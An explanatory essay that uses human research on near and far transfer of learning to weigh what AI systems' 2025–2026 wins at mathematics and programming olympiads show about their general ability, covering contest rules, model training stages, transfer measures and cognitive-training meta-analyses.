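# Human far-transfer research and what contest wins show about general ability in AI

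## Contest wins and what people infer from them

Transfer is the effect of learning one task on performance at another. A car driver who easily learns to drive a van shows near transfer, because the two tasks are similar. A child whose arithmetic improved because of chess lessons would show far transfer, because chess and arithmetic have little in common. In more than a century of experiments, psychologists have mostly found that skills carry over to similar tasks but seldom to distant ones.

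In 2025 and 2026, AI systems first matched and then outscored the strongest human entrants at international contests in mathematics and programming. In arguments about what these results mean, people now cite the research on human far transfer, or a folk version of it. They draw opposite conclusions about what else such a system can do, and both sides argue from what they believe about people.

### The contests

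The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) began in 1959. Countries send teams, but each student works alone, and entrants must be under 20, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. The 2026 contest in Shanghai drew 666 students on 117 teams, according to *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026), from the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), which organises the US team. There are six problems worth seven points each, for a maximum score of 42. Chen (2026) writes in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that entrants must supply a rigorous proof as well as the right answer, with no logical errors or missing conditions.

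The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is the main programming equivalent for individual students. Nearly 400 students from more than 90 countries and regions came to the August 2026 contest in Tashkent, according to People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules. Contestants get two five-hour sessions with three problems in each. A solution is a program, which the organisers run against hidden test cases under limits on time and memory. Each problem is worth 100 points, divided into subtasks, so a program that works but is too slow for the largest inputs still earns some points. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem, and about the top twelfth of contestants win gold.

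University students compete in the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) in teams of three. ICPC organisers counted 60,948 students in the contest year leading to the 2026 World Finals, where at most 140 universities get a place. Each team at the finals shares one computer for five hours. A team gets credit for a program only if it passes every hidden test. Teams rank by the number of problems they solve, then by time, with 20 minutes added for each wrong submission on a problem they eventually solve. The top four teams win gold.

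The AtCoder World Tour Finals is a yearly event in Japan for the world's best competitive programmers. Problems in its Algorithm division need a lot of thought and relatively little code, according to the competitor known as Psyho, cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026).

In all four contests the organisers know in advance that every problem has a solution, and they can tell fairly quickly whether an entrant has found it.

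### The AI results

In 2024, AI systems did respectably in these contests, but human contestants could still beat them. The Express Tribune reports that Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the IMO with systems specialised for mathematics. OpenAI's system finished in the 49th percentile at the IOI, just short of a bronze medal.

A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 at the IMO, enough for a gold medal. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirmed Google DeepMind's result and called its solutions "astonishing in many respects" (Dawn, 2025). Software and AI blogger Simon Willison noted that both models solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, which the setters intend to be the hardest. Only six of the 630 students got full marks on it. Google DeepMind prepared its model for IMO questions, while OpenAI said it had not optimised its model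 for them.

AI systems solved the sixth problem in July 2026. RedNote, a Shanghai social media company known in China as Xiaohongshu, scored 42 out of 42 with its model dots-note-3.0. Chen reports that it is the lightest of the three models in its family. Huawei's system, Celia, also had a perfect score. RedNote said that no large language model had previously earned a perfect score under the IMO's official judging.

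Progress in programming contests has been just as quick. OpenAI solved all 12 problems at the ICPC World Finals in September 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025), its system got the same problem file and the same five hours as the students, and an official ICPC judge assessed its submissions. GPT-5, a general model already on sale, solved 11 of the problems, and an experimental model solved the last. Willison (2025) adds that OpenAI's system could run code but had no internet access. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 problems in a combined 677 minutes, which would have put it second among the university teams, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

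The 2026 AtCoder finals, where OpenAI played an exhibition match against the human finalists, were a harder test because OpenAI's staff had not seen AtCoder problems as difficult as the hardest two of the five. OpenAI's system had usually finished earlier AtCoder contests in under an hour, but after two hours it had still not solved two of the problems despite repeated attempts. No human had solved more than one problem by then. The system solved the first of the two after about three hours and the second near the end. Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works at OpenAI, said the underlying model was comparable to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released that week, with a small amount of extra software to spread the work over more computing power. He said OpenAI could not have solved most of these problems six months earlier.

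About a month later, Ficek and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA ran a system on the IOI 2026 problems during the contest itself, before the problems were public. They kept to the contestants' time limit, submission limit and ban on internet access. For each problem, the system wrote 200 candidate programs, submitted ten that differed from one another, and used the resulting scores to guide the next batch. It did this four times, then wrote 1,000 candidates for a fifth and last batch, for a total of about 1,800 programs per problem. It ran on as many as 760 of NVIDIA's high-end processors. The system scored 535.4 out of 600. After the contest, the researchers ran a simpler version of the procedure five more times and averaged 521.7, so the live score was not a fluke.

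CPHOF, a site that records programming contest results, lists the human standings for the ICPC. The AI systems placed as follows against the human entrants.

| Contest | Developer | AI score | Human entrants | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | 35 of 42 | 67 of 630 won gold, five with full marks | The Express Tribune, Dawn |
| IOI 2025 | OpenAI | Gold level, sixth place | Five of 330 finished ahead | The Decoder |
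| ICPC 2025 | OpenAI | 12 of 12 problems | Best team solved 11 | CPHOF |
| ICPC 2025 | Google DeepMind | 10 of 12 problems | One team would have ranked higher | Google DeepMind |
| IMO 2026 | RedNote, Huawei | 42 of 42 | Seven of 666 had full marks | The Standard |
| AtCoder finals 2026 | OpenAI | 8,300 points | Best score 4,300 | The Decoder |
| IOI 2026 | NVIDIA | 535.4 of 600 | Best score 498.27 | Ficek and colleagues |

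In mathematics, the share of contestants who did as well as the AI systems fell from about a tenth to about a hundredth within a year, and in the two programming contests of 2026 no human did as well. These contestants are an unusual group, since students reach a world final only by doing well in earlier rounds. The resources also differed. An IOI contestant works alone at one keyboard, and Ficek and colleagues say that their result compares systems under equal time and submission limits but not equal resources.

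### Training a language model

These systems are built around a large language model, a program that produces text one fragment at a time and whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train the model in stages, only some of which resemble a student's preparation for an olympiad.

In pre-training, the first stage, the model takes in a passage from a very large collection of text and assigns a probability to every fragment that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the actual next fragment more probable. After enough repetitions, the model can continue almost any kind of text, including mathematics and computer code, though nobody has yet given it an explicit task.

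In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. Training works much as before, but on a chosen set of good solutions. Ficek and colleagues gathered 22,000 programming problems and used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to write 1.2 million worked solutions. They then trained a small model from another company, NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano, to reproduce those solutions.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own scored attempts instead of on examples. A program or a person scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Ficek and colleagues did this with 2,847 problems. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, and an attempt earned 1 if the program it wrote got full credit and 0 if it did not. Because the method compares attempts at the same problem, the model learns nothing from problems it always fails or always solves. Most of the learning therefore happens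 on problems at the edge of what the model can already do.

A base model is the model as it was before the extra training under study. It may already have been through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning of some other kind. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks that researchers use to score models. A model may have seen the answers to an old contest's problems during training, which isn't a concern with a live contest, so researchers who reuse old problems as a benchmark have to keep them out of the training data. Ficek and colleagues removed the IOI 2025 problems from their training set for this reason.

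In their IOI 2025 tests, the small base model scored 130 out of 600 with a single attempt at each problem. Supervised fine-tuning raised that to 280, and adding reinforcement learning raised it to 291. With 50 submissions per problem and feedback after each batch, the same model reached 468, above the gold medal cutoff of 438.3. Reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning first raised the base model's score only from 21.7% of the available points to 24.9%.

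A much larger NVIDIA model, Nemotron-3-Ultra, scored 45.5% on IOI 2025 before the researchers gave it any of this contest training, and 50.7% after one pass through fewer than half a million worked solutions. The small model scored 48.5% after three passes through 1.2 million solutions, followed by reinforcement learning. The large model also needed repeated attempts. Its single-attempt score of 304 points was far below the gold line, and it reached 502 with 50 submissions per problem and feedback after each batch. Given many attempts, a gold-medal score can come from a strong general model with a little practice or a weak one with a great deal of it, so inferring general ability from the medal requires knowing which kind of model won it.

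The small model also improved on the ICPC 2025 problems, from 16.9% solved to 51.0%. Ficek and colleagues say these gains "transfer beyond IOI". This is near transfer at most, since the training problems came from 16 families of programming contest and the ICPC problems are of the same kind.

### Two opposite inferences

Within days of the 2025 IMO results, people were drawing conclusions about what AI could do beyond contests. Junehyuk Jung, a mathematician at Brown University and a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind, told Reuters that AI was less than a year away from helping mathematicians with unsolved research problems. He thought the same could apply in fields such as physics. Jung himself won an IMO gold medal in 2003 before becoming a research mathematician, and careers like his make the step from contest to research look natural. People infer that because a person who wins such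 a contest has general ability, a machine that wins it does too.

The opposite inference, also drawn from people, is that a machine's skills will stay in the activity where it acquired them because people's skills do. Ficek and colleagues come closer to this view when they warn that their findings may not generalise beyond competitive programming, but their warning is about a training recipe, not everything their model can do.

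The two beliefs about people are compatible. Contest winners could be able at many things even if their contest training did nothing for them outside the contest. The beliefs conflict only when people use them to predict what a machine can do. Both predictions can be tested. A century of experiments bears on what each belief assumes about people. Experiments on language models, and the record of contest-winning systems at other work, bear on whether the same holds for machines.

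## Near and far transfer, and how the distance is measured

To show far transfer, a researcher has to measure how much practice on one task improved performance on another, and show that the two tasks have little in common. Psychologists have a standard way to measure the improvement, but they have argued since 1901 about how to tell what two tasks have in common. Until they settle that, nobody can say for certain whether a given result was near or far transfer.

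### The amount of transfer

The task that someone practises first is the source, and the task on which the researcher looks for an effect is the target. One group of learners practises the source and then learns the target, while a control group learns only the target. Payne (1982), in *Conducting Studies of Transfer of Learning*, a guide for US Air Force researchers who study flight simulators, compares the groups with this formula:

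percent transfer = 100 × (C − X) / C

C is the average amount of practice that the control group needs to reach a set standard on the target task. X is the average for the group that practised the source task first. Researchers can count practice in hours, trials or errors. If the control group needs 10 hours of flying and a group that trained in a simulator first needs 5, transfer is 50%. If both need 10, it is zero. If the simulator group needs 12, it is −20%, because the earlier practice interfered with learning to fly.

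In *The Incremental Transfer Effectiveness of a Ground-Based General Aviation Trainer*, Povenmire and Roscoe (1972) assigned student pilots at the University of Illinois to 0, 3, 7 or 11 hours in a ground trainer, then counted how many hours in the aeroplane each student needed to pass the final flight check.

| Hours in trainer | Average flying hours to pass | Flying hours saved | Percent transfer | Flying hours saved per trainer hour |
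|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (control) | 45.42 | | | |
| 3 | 40.26 | 5.16 | 11% | 1.72 |
| 7 | 38.62 | 6.80 | 15% | 0.97 |
| 11 | 37.93 | 7.49 | 16% | 0.68 |

Payne calls the figure in the last column the transfer effectiveness ratio. Researchers need it because percent transfer doesn't count the time learners spend on the source. The students with 11 trainer hours have the highest percent transfer, but they trained for about 49 hours in all, more than the control group. The evidence is a little weaker than the table suggests. The averages cover only the 46 of the 65 students who passed. When Povenmire and Roscoe instead estimated when each student reached a fixed score on a performance scale, the savings were nearly the same, but students varied so much that chance could explain the savings.

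If the target test produces scores instead of hours, the formula becomes 100 × (X − C) / C, so the result depends heavily on the control group's score. Contest training raised the small NVIDIA model's score on the ICPC problems from 16.9% to 51.0%, which is 202% transfer if the model before that training serves as the control. The same 34-point gain from a start of 40% would be only 85% transfer.

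Negative transfer is easy to produce in a laboratory. The National Research Council's *Learning and Transfer* (2000) describes an experiment by Luchins and Luchins in which people had to measure out a set amount of water with three jars. Some of them first practised on five problems that the same roundabout method would solve. They were then given problems with a short cut, such as getting 20 units from jars holding 23, 49 and 3. Of the adults who had practised, 74% still used the roundabout method (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), while everyone in the control group subtracted 3 from 23.

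### What two tasks have in common

Around 1900 many teachers believed in formal discipline, the doctrine that hard subjects such as Latin strengthen general powers like attention and reasoning. Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested a modest version of this idea in 1901. Their volunteers guessed the areas of rectangles between 10 and 100 square centimetres, some making a thousand guesses or more, and learned the true area after each guess. The researchers tested them on other shapes before and after this practice. With one exception, people improved less on the other shapes than on rectangles like those they had practised on, and a few people did not improve on the tests at all.

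Thorndike and Woodworth then compared guesses for areas only one square centimetre apart. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for an area of 41 and 3.1 for an area of 42. Jumps like this could have been luck, but they calculated that in four of the six sets of guesses, luck would produce so many jumps only about once in 400 times or less. They concluded that what people call one ability, such as judging areas, is a bundle of small separate abilities.

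Thorndike and Woodworth held that practice on one task improves another only where the two share identical elements. Thorndike's example was that learning to add helps with multiplying because multiplying partly consists of adding. In the area experiment, a person might judge a triangle by comparing it with a rectangle of known size, or might remember a habit of guessing too low. Either method would work for both shapes.

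Thorndike and Woodworth deliberately tested only tasks closely related to the practised one, although people often cite their study as the first evidence against far transfer. They thought common observation and some preliminary experiments had already shown that, for example, practice in noticing words would not help with mental arithmetic. Later summaries also overstate the result. Dekker, Otto and Summerfield (2022), in *Curriculum learning for human compositional generalization*, write that people trained on rectangles showed no improvement on other shapes, when most of them did improve, though less than on rectangles. Thorndike and Woodworth themselves pointed out that they measured how well people did on a test, not how quickly people could improve with further practice, so they would have missed any training that only made later learning faster. Counting the hours people need to reach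 a set standard, as Povenmire and Roscoe did, would detect this benefit.

Charles Judd objected in 1908 that people can also carry over a general principle. He had boys throw darts at a target under 12 inches of water. Light bends as it leaves water, so the target is not where it seems to be. Half the boys got an explanation of this, but at first it made no difference. When the depth was reduced to 4 inches, the boys who had heard the explanation adjusted quickly and the others kept missing.

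Judd published no scores and did not say how many boys took part. In 1941 Gordon Hendrickson and William Schroeder tried something similar with 90 boys, using an air gun because their darts kept bouncing off the water. They split the boys into three equal groups. One got no explanation, one got a short explanation, and one got the same text plus a sentence saying that deeper water shifts the image further. At the first depth, six inches, the groups needed on average 9.10, 8.50 and 7.73 shots before they could hit the target reliably. At the new depth, two inches, they needed 6.03, 5.37 and 4.63. The fullest explanation therefore reduced the practice needed by 15% at six inches and 23% at two inches, but all three groups improved by about three shots between depths. The theory helped, though less of the help was transfer than Judd's account suggests, and only the gap between the best and worst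 groups at two inches was too large to attribute comfortably to chance.

Judd and Thorndike also disagreed less than they seemed to, because Thorndike counted general principles and ideas of method among his elements. That saved his theory but made it hard to refute. If a principle can be an element, someone can always find a shared element to explain a case of transfer, and Thorndike admitted that it was often impossible to say exactly what two abilities shared.

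Mark Singley and John Anderson made the idea testable in *The Transfer of Cognitive Skill* (1989) by defining the elements in advance. They described a skill as a set of production rules, each pairing a condition with an action, such as "if the goal is to delete a word and the cursor is at its start, press a certain key." They wrote out the rules for several text editors and counted how many each pair shared. People learned a second editor faster than their first, and the number of shared rules predicted how much faster, even for editors that looked quite different on the screen.

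The National Research Council notes that Singley and Anderson held learning time to be roughly proportional to the amount there is to learn, so rule counts can replace learning times in the transfer formula. Suppose a new editor takes 100 rules and the learner already has 60 of them. The control group must learn 100 and the experienced group 40, so transfer is 100 × (100 − 40) / 100, or 60%. In general, percent transfer is the share of the target's rules that the learner already has. Distance therefore depends on direction, and can be shorter from a broad skill to a narrow one than the other way. If the old editor has 300 rules, someone going from the new editor to the old one already has the same 60 rules but needs 300, so transfer is only 20%.

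The method's weakness is that someone has to write out all the rules for both tasks. Researchers could do that for text editors in the 1980s, but nobody has a list of rules for doing research in mathematics.

### Automatic and deliberate transfer

Shared elements do not help a learner who fails to notice them. Perkins and Salomon (1992), in *Transfer of Learning*, distinguish two ways a skill can carry over. In low-road transfer, a familiar situation triggers a well-practised routine. For example, a car driver who rents a small truck can drive it more or less automatically because the steering wheel and gear shift are familiar. In high-road transfer, the learner deliberately works out a general pattern and looks for other places to use it, as when a chess player new to politics asks what controlling the centre would mean there. This takes time and effort, but it can extend a skill to tasks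 that look nothing like the one where it was learned.

They also doubt that distance can be measured exactly, writing that near and far "resist precise codification". Their best example is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving rings between pegs, which researchers have disguised as a story about monsters passing crystal globes to one another. The two puzzles are very near if distance is measured by shared rules, which are logically the same, but far apart if it is measured by appearance. People who have solved one usually don't see the connection and carry nothing over to the other, but they can transfer what they learned once somebody points it out. An experimenter who gives no hint and finds no transfer therefore cannot tell whether people lacked the skill or just did not think of using it.

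### Nine dimensions instead of one distance

By the end of the twentieth century, some psychologists claimed that far transfer almost never happens, while others claimed that teachers could reliably produce it. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, argue that the two camps were comparing "apples and oranges" because researchers had not said in what respect their tasks were far apart. Dinsmore et al. (2014) cite a review of educational studies from 2003 to 2009, which found that many did not define transfer at all.

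Barnett and Ceci describe every transfer study by nine dimensions. Three concern the content, meaning what the learner carries over:

- Learned skill: a fixed procedure, a way of representing a problem, or a general principle.
- Performance change: whether the researcher looks for more speed, more accuracy or a better choice of approach.
- Memory demands: whether the learner only has to carry out the skill, or must also remember it and recognise that it applies.

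The other six concern the context, and each runs from near to far:

- Knowledge domain: the subject matter.
- Physical context: the place.
- Temporal context: the time between training and test.
- Functional context: the purpose, such as schoolwork, a job or play.
- Social context: whether people work alone or with others.
- Modality: the form of the task, such as writing, speaking or working with one's hands.

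Barnett and Ceci reject a single effect size for far transfer because studies given that label can test very different conditions. An effect size here is the difference between groups, measured in standard deviations. Suppose one study teaches a principle, tests it an hour later in the same classroom on a different subject, and finds an effect of 0.8. Another tests the principle on the subject in which it was taught, but three years later at work, and finds an effect of zero. Both could count as far transfer, but their average of 0.4 describes neither. Barnett and Ceci conclude that substantial evidence supports transfer under some conditions, but that nobody has tested the critical conditions for many important questions.

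Their scheme makes that second conclusion hard to avoid. Even if each context dimension had only a near and a far setting, there would be 64 combinations, and the content dimensions multiply that number further. No research literature will cover them all. The scheme also doesn't weight its dimensions, so it doesn't show whether a change of subject matters more than a three-year delay.

### Four targets for olympiad training

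The dimensions still help show what a contest result would have to carry over to. In this example, the source is a student's training for the International Mathematical Olympiad, which involves working through hundreds of past problems and writing out proofs by hand, alone and against the clock. The table places four possible targets on these dimensions.

| Dimension | New olympiad problem | Open research problem | Bug in a large codebase | Advice on a legal dispute |
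|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned skill | Known techniques | Some techniques, habits of proof | Habit of checking every case | Habit of careful argument |
| Performance change | More points in the time allowed | A proof, or part of one | A correct repair, sooner | Sounder advice |
| Memory demands | Pick a technique without a hint | Pick one, or invent one | Notice that proof habits apply | Notice that proof habits apply |
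| Knowledge domain | Same | Mathematics, mostly beyond school topics | Software | Law |
| Physical context | Exam hall | Office or home | Office, at a computer | Office, perhaps a court |
| Temporal context | Weeks later | Years later | Years later | Years later |
| Functional context | Winning a contest | Finding out something new | Keeping a product working | Protecting a client |
| Social context | Alone | Often with co-authors | With the team that owns the code | With a client, against an opponent |
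| Modality | Short written proof | Long written proof | Reading, editing and running code | Documents and conversation |

A new olympiad problem is near on every context dimension, and legal advice is far on all of them. The research problem and the bug fall in between and are harder to rank. The research problem shares its subject and its written proofs with the olympiad, while the bug differs in both subject and kind of work. But the bug is closer to the olympiad in how quickly the result is known, since a programmer can run the repaired program to see whether it works and a contestant gets a verdict within hours, while a mathematician may wait months for a colleague to check a proof. If the source were training for the programming olympiad, the bug would be much nearer and the research problem further away.

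The table's nine dimensions also leave out difficulty and whether an answer exists, which may be the largest difference between contests and research. Olympiad entrants know that a solution exists, that it uses school mathematics and that a strong student can find it in an afternoon, but nobody knows any of this about an open problem. A target task can be near on the table's dimensions and still be too hard for everyone. If a former olympiad winner fails to solve a famous open problem, that does not show that olympiad training fails to transfer to research, since people without the training also fail. To measure transfer, a researcher would need research problems that some people in the control group can solve.

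Several of the context dimensions mean little for a language model. The same text is the same input in an exam hall or an office, and the model's parameters do not change over time unless developers train it again. Subject, purpose and modality still matter. For example, a model that can write proofs may not be able to search through thousands of files and run tests.

### Distance for the learner

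All of these schemes let an outside observer compare two tasks and decide how far apart they are, but the distance depends on how the learner thinks about the tasks. The National Research Council describes a student who practised remembering strings of digits for more than a year and went from about seven digits to 70 or more. He could still remember only about seven letters, although an observer would expect letters to be a near target. He had been turning the digits into running times for famous races, so that 3591 became a mile in 3 minutes 59.1 seconds, and that does not work with letters.

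Dekker and colleagues showed the same thing in a controlled experiment. People learned where on a screen to drag a figure when they saw a coloured shape. In one version, colour and shape together determined the row and column. Participants trained on nine of the 25 combinations, then worked out the positions for the other 16. One group saw all the training items that varied along one axis, then all those that varied along the other, while another group saw the items in mixed order. Among people who had learned the training items, 47 of 58 in the ordered group could work out the new positions, against 36 of 60 in the mixed group. The order of practice changed how many people found the underlying pattern, even though any measure of distance based only on the training and test tasks would be the same for both groups.

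An observer can usually make a fair guess about what a person has practised. A teenager who has spent three years on olympiad problems has probably not practised law. A language model's pre-training text, by contrast, may include court judgments, legal textbooks and the source code of large programs, along with old olympiad solutions. Developers of the leading systems do not fully disclose that text or the tasks they use in reinforcement learning. So when a contest-winning model gives good legal advice, nobody outside the company can tell whether its contest skill transferred to a distant field or whether it had practised something very similar. Failures are also hard to interpret, because outsiders don't know what the model had practised and failed to use.

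*Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* reports that in research on people, too, some writers consider the concept of transfer unworkable, while some find almost no transfer and others find it everywhere. The concept is still worth keeping, because the amount of transfer can be measured without knowing the distance. A researcher who has the base model can train it on a known set of contest problems, test it on legal work before and after, and apply the formula, with the original base model as the control. The base model's earlier training data is the same on both sides of the comparison.

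Distance then means only how much the target differs from the extra training that the researcher supplied. Because that training set is known, the researcher can describe the difference on Barnett and Ceci's dimensions. This doesn't show how a gain came about. The extra training might build a new skill, or it might get the model to use one it already had, much as a hint does for people with the monsters and globes. To tell these apart, the researcher can first try a hint on the base model and see how much of the gain appears without the extra training.

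## Does training one skill improve others in people?

Researchers have run hundreds of experiments in which they train people on one task and test them on others. The average gain on distant tasks is small, and most of it disappears when the control group also does something demanding. The main exceptions are long programmes, especially schooling.

Comparing people who already have a skill with people who don't cannot show whether training that skill improves others. Strong chess players do better than average on intelligence tests, but able people may be more likely to take up chess and do well at it.

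### What the control group does

Researchers usually test everyone before and after the training, then calculate:

effect size = (average gain of trained group − average gain of control group) / standard deviation of scores before training

Researchers subtract the control group's gain from the trained group's because people tend to score higher the second time they take a test. Suppose the trained group gains 8 points on an intelligence test with a standard deviation of 15, and the control group gains 5. The effect size is (8 − 5) / 15, or 0.2.

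A passive control group takes the two tests and does nothing special in between. The trained group differs from it in more than the training, because trained people have also spent weeks on something new, received attention from researchers, and come to expect improvement, which may make them try harder on the second test. An active control group spends the same weeks on another engaging activity, which helps separate the effect of the training from the effects of expectation and attention. If a programme does nothing for reasoning, but expecting to improve raises scores by 0.2 standard deviations, an experiment with a passive control group will show an effect of 0.2 and one with a good active control group will show none.

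Much of this research is on training working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. In one common exercise, the n-back task, people see a series of items and say whether each one matches the item a set number of places earlier. In *N‐back training and transfer effects revealed by behavioral responses and EEG*, young adults did ten n-back sessions and then improved on Raven's matrices, a reasoning test that uses abstract patterns. This could be far transfer, but the control group did no training, so the participants' expectations could have produced some or all of the gain.

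Some control groups are called active but do undemanding tasks. *Cognitive training*, a later review by Gobet and Sala, describes a laboratory in Padua that ran more than ten studies of one memory exercise for older adults. Nearly all of them reported medium to large effects on both near and far transfer tests, but the control groups often filled in questionnaires about their lives. Another team compared the same exercise with a visual search task that got harder as people improved, and found small near transfer and no far transfer.

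### Chess, music and working memory

A meta-analysis averages the effect sizes of many studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. In *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, Sala and Gobet (2017) report three meta-analyses of experiments that gave children and young adolescents chess lessons, music lessons or working-memory training. For music and working memory, there were enough studies to separate the two kinds of control group.

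| Training | Tested on | Effect against passive controls | Effect against active controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | Other cognitive and school skills | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | Other cognitive and school skills | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Working memory | Other memory tasks | 0.46 | 0.44 |

The last row makes the other two more convincing. If active control groups hid real effects, they should also have hidden near transfer, the gain on other memory tasks, but that gain hardly changed.

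Chess training at first seemed to transfer best, with an effect size of 0.34 overall and 0.38 on mathematics tests. But only one chess study had an active control group, and its effect size was 0.10.

*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) then pooled 14 meta-analyses, a method called second-order meta-analysis. Together they covered 332 samples, 1,555 effect sizes and 21,968 people. The programmes were working-memory training, video games, music, chess and "exergames", which combine mental games with physical exercise. Every study had a control group and a test before training, and participants had not chosen the training themselves.

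Most of the individual studies were too small to trust. A typical group had about 20 people, and an experiment of that size has a good chance of detecting only effects of about 0.8 or 0.9 standard deviations, which is implausibly large for a few weeks of exercises. To detect an effect of 0.3 reliably, researchers would need about 175 people in each group. Small studies therefore reach statistical significance mostly when chance exaggerates the measured effect, and journals are more likely to publish significant results.

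Sala and colleagues corrected for this publication bias mainly by regressing each study's effect size on its standard error, which is larger in smaller studies. If small studies report bigger effects than large ones, researchers can fit a line through the results to estimate the effect in a study with no standard error. The averages below appear with and without this correction.

| Studies included | Near transfer, working-memory training | Far transfer, working-memory training | Far transfer, all programmes |
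|---|---|---|---|
| All control groups | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| All control groups, corrected for publication bias | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Active control groups only | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Active control groups only, corrected for publication bias | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

An effect of 0.12 would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. An effect of 0.04 is too small for anyone to notice. Near transfer remains after both corrections, and it was larger in children than in adults. But Sala and colleagues doubt that the training improves working memory itself. Working memory predicts how well people do at school and at work, so a real gain should carry over to other skills. They think it more likely that people learn how to do a certain kind of memory test.

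The correction involves some judgement. When the regression gave no sign of a real effect, Sala and colleagues generally chose the corrected estimate closest to zero, and they assumed that training cannot do harm. These choices matter less because the uncorrected average against active control groups is already only 0.04.

The conclusion that the lack of far transfer is "an invariant of human cognition" goes beyond what these experiments can establish. The training lasted weeks or months, not years, and the averages include only tests taken immediately afterwards. The evidence on chess is especially limited, because only three samples had active control groups and their results are consistent with anything from a small harm to a gain of 0.25.

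### Brain training

Several companies sell brain training, computer exercises that are supposed to improve thinking in general. In 2010 Adrian Owen and colleagues published an experiment with 11,430 people that tested six weeks of online training in reasoning, memory, planning, spatial skills and attention. A control group instead searched the internet for answers to obscure questions. According to *Evaluating Weaknesses of “Perceptual-Cognitive Training” and “Brain Training” Methods in Sport*, people improved on the tasks they had practised but not on untrained tasks, even ones that seemed closely related.

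*Online games training aging brains* objects that many people in Owen's experiment did little of the training. Owen's team included anyone who had completed at least two sessions, although the average was about 24. The paper's own experiment, which used games for older people, found a modest improvement in inductive reasoning but none on two tests each of task switching, working memory and divided attention. The paper warns against too much optimism.

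*Practice makes perfect, but to what end?* reports a smaller trial that avoided some of these problems. Researchers assigned 103 healthy older adults to three months of either a commercial brain-training app or an active control activity. The app's users improved on every task they had practised, but did no better than the control group on tests of working memory, processing speed, attention or language.

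*Enhancing Cognitive Abilities with Comprehensive Training* (Hardy, Nelson and colleagues, 2015) reports the best result for brain training. Most of the researchers worked for Lumos Labs, which sells brain training. They argue that earlier experiments used too few exercises, too few people and too little time. They ran a ten-week trial with several thousand people in which the control group did online crossword puzzles. The trained group gained about a quarter of a standard deviation more on a combined score from several tests. The trial deserves some weight because it was large and had an active control group. But the tests were short computer tasks, some similar to the training exercises, so part of the gain was probably near transfer.

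### The case for cognitive training

In 2019, 48 researchers who study cognitive training, led by Shawn Green, called for more funding and better experiments. They argued that every programme is different, so a label such as "brain training" is not very informative, and that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. If they are right, some programmes could work even though the average effect is zero.

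Gobet and Sala reply that researchers can test this. Effect sizes differ between studies because each study tests a different small group of people. A meta-analysis can estimate how much variation would remain if every study were enormous. For far transfer, that estimate was close to zero, both between studies and between programmes, after accounting for the type of control group. Chance alone would produce a few successes among hundreds of trials.

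Defenders also dispute how much the type of control group matters. In 2020 Jacky Au and colleagues compared active with passive control groups across many studies and found no meaningful difference. Gobet and Sala object that Au's team counted some studies more than once and mixed near with far transfer, and that expectation seems to make little difference to near transfer. They partly agree, because they found that passive control groups did not inflate effects in video-game experiments. In working-memory training, they estimate that passive control groups inflate far-transfer effects by 0.15 to 0.20 at most.

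Meta-analyses disagree about whether video games improve cognitive skills. A 2018 meta-analysis by Benoit Bediou, Daphne Bavelier and colleagues found that action games improved perception, attention and other cognitive skills by 0.34 standard deviations. Sala and colleagues, counting only experiments on adults that met their criteria, found an improvement of 0.08, which fell to about zero after they corrected for publication bias. Green and Bavelier's experiments found much larger effects than other researchers' experiments did. Gobet and Sala think the likely reasons are unreported results and papers that treated overlapping groups of people as separate ones. Green and Bavelier have since published corrections to some of their findings.

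Another defence is that training helps some people and not others. In some experiments, the people who improved most on the memory exercise also improved most on the reasoning test. Gobet and Sala point out that this can happen without any transfer, because someone who is alert on the day of the final tests will do well on both. They add that if the average effect is zero and some people benefit, the training must harm others, which is hard to believe.

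That last argument holds only if the average is exactly zero. Sala and colleagues pooled all the individual studies with active control groups and found an average far-transfer effect of 0.03 before correction, with a plausible range from 0.00 to 0.07. The average would be the same if a tenth of people gained 0.3 and nobody else gained anything. The evidence rules out a useful benefit for most people, but not for a small minority that researchers have yet to identify.

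### Learning to program

Experiments on programming are closer to the contests than experiments on working memory, which few people train for its own sake. *The Cognitive Benefits of Learning Computer Programming* (Scherer, Siddiq and Sánchez Viveros, 2018) pooled 105 studies with 539 effect sizes. Students who learned to program did better than control groups on tests of programming (effect size 0.75) and on tests of other skills (0.47). The second effect is about four times the uncorrected average for chess, music, games and memory training.

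The benefit varied by subject. A follow-up article, *Some Evidence on the Cognitive Benefits of Learning to Code* (Scherer, Siddiq and Sánchez-Scherer, 2021), reports effects between 0.37 and 0.73 on creative thinking, mathematics, metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking), reasoning and spatial skills. Literacy and general school achievement benefited least. This pattern makes sense if transfer depends on shared elements, because programmers also have to break a problem into parts, represent it in symbols and check their work for errors.

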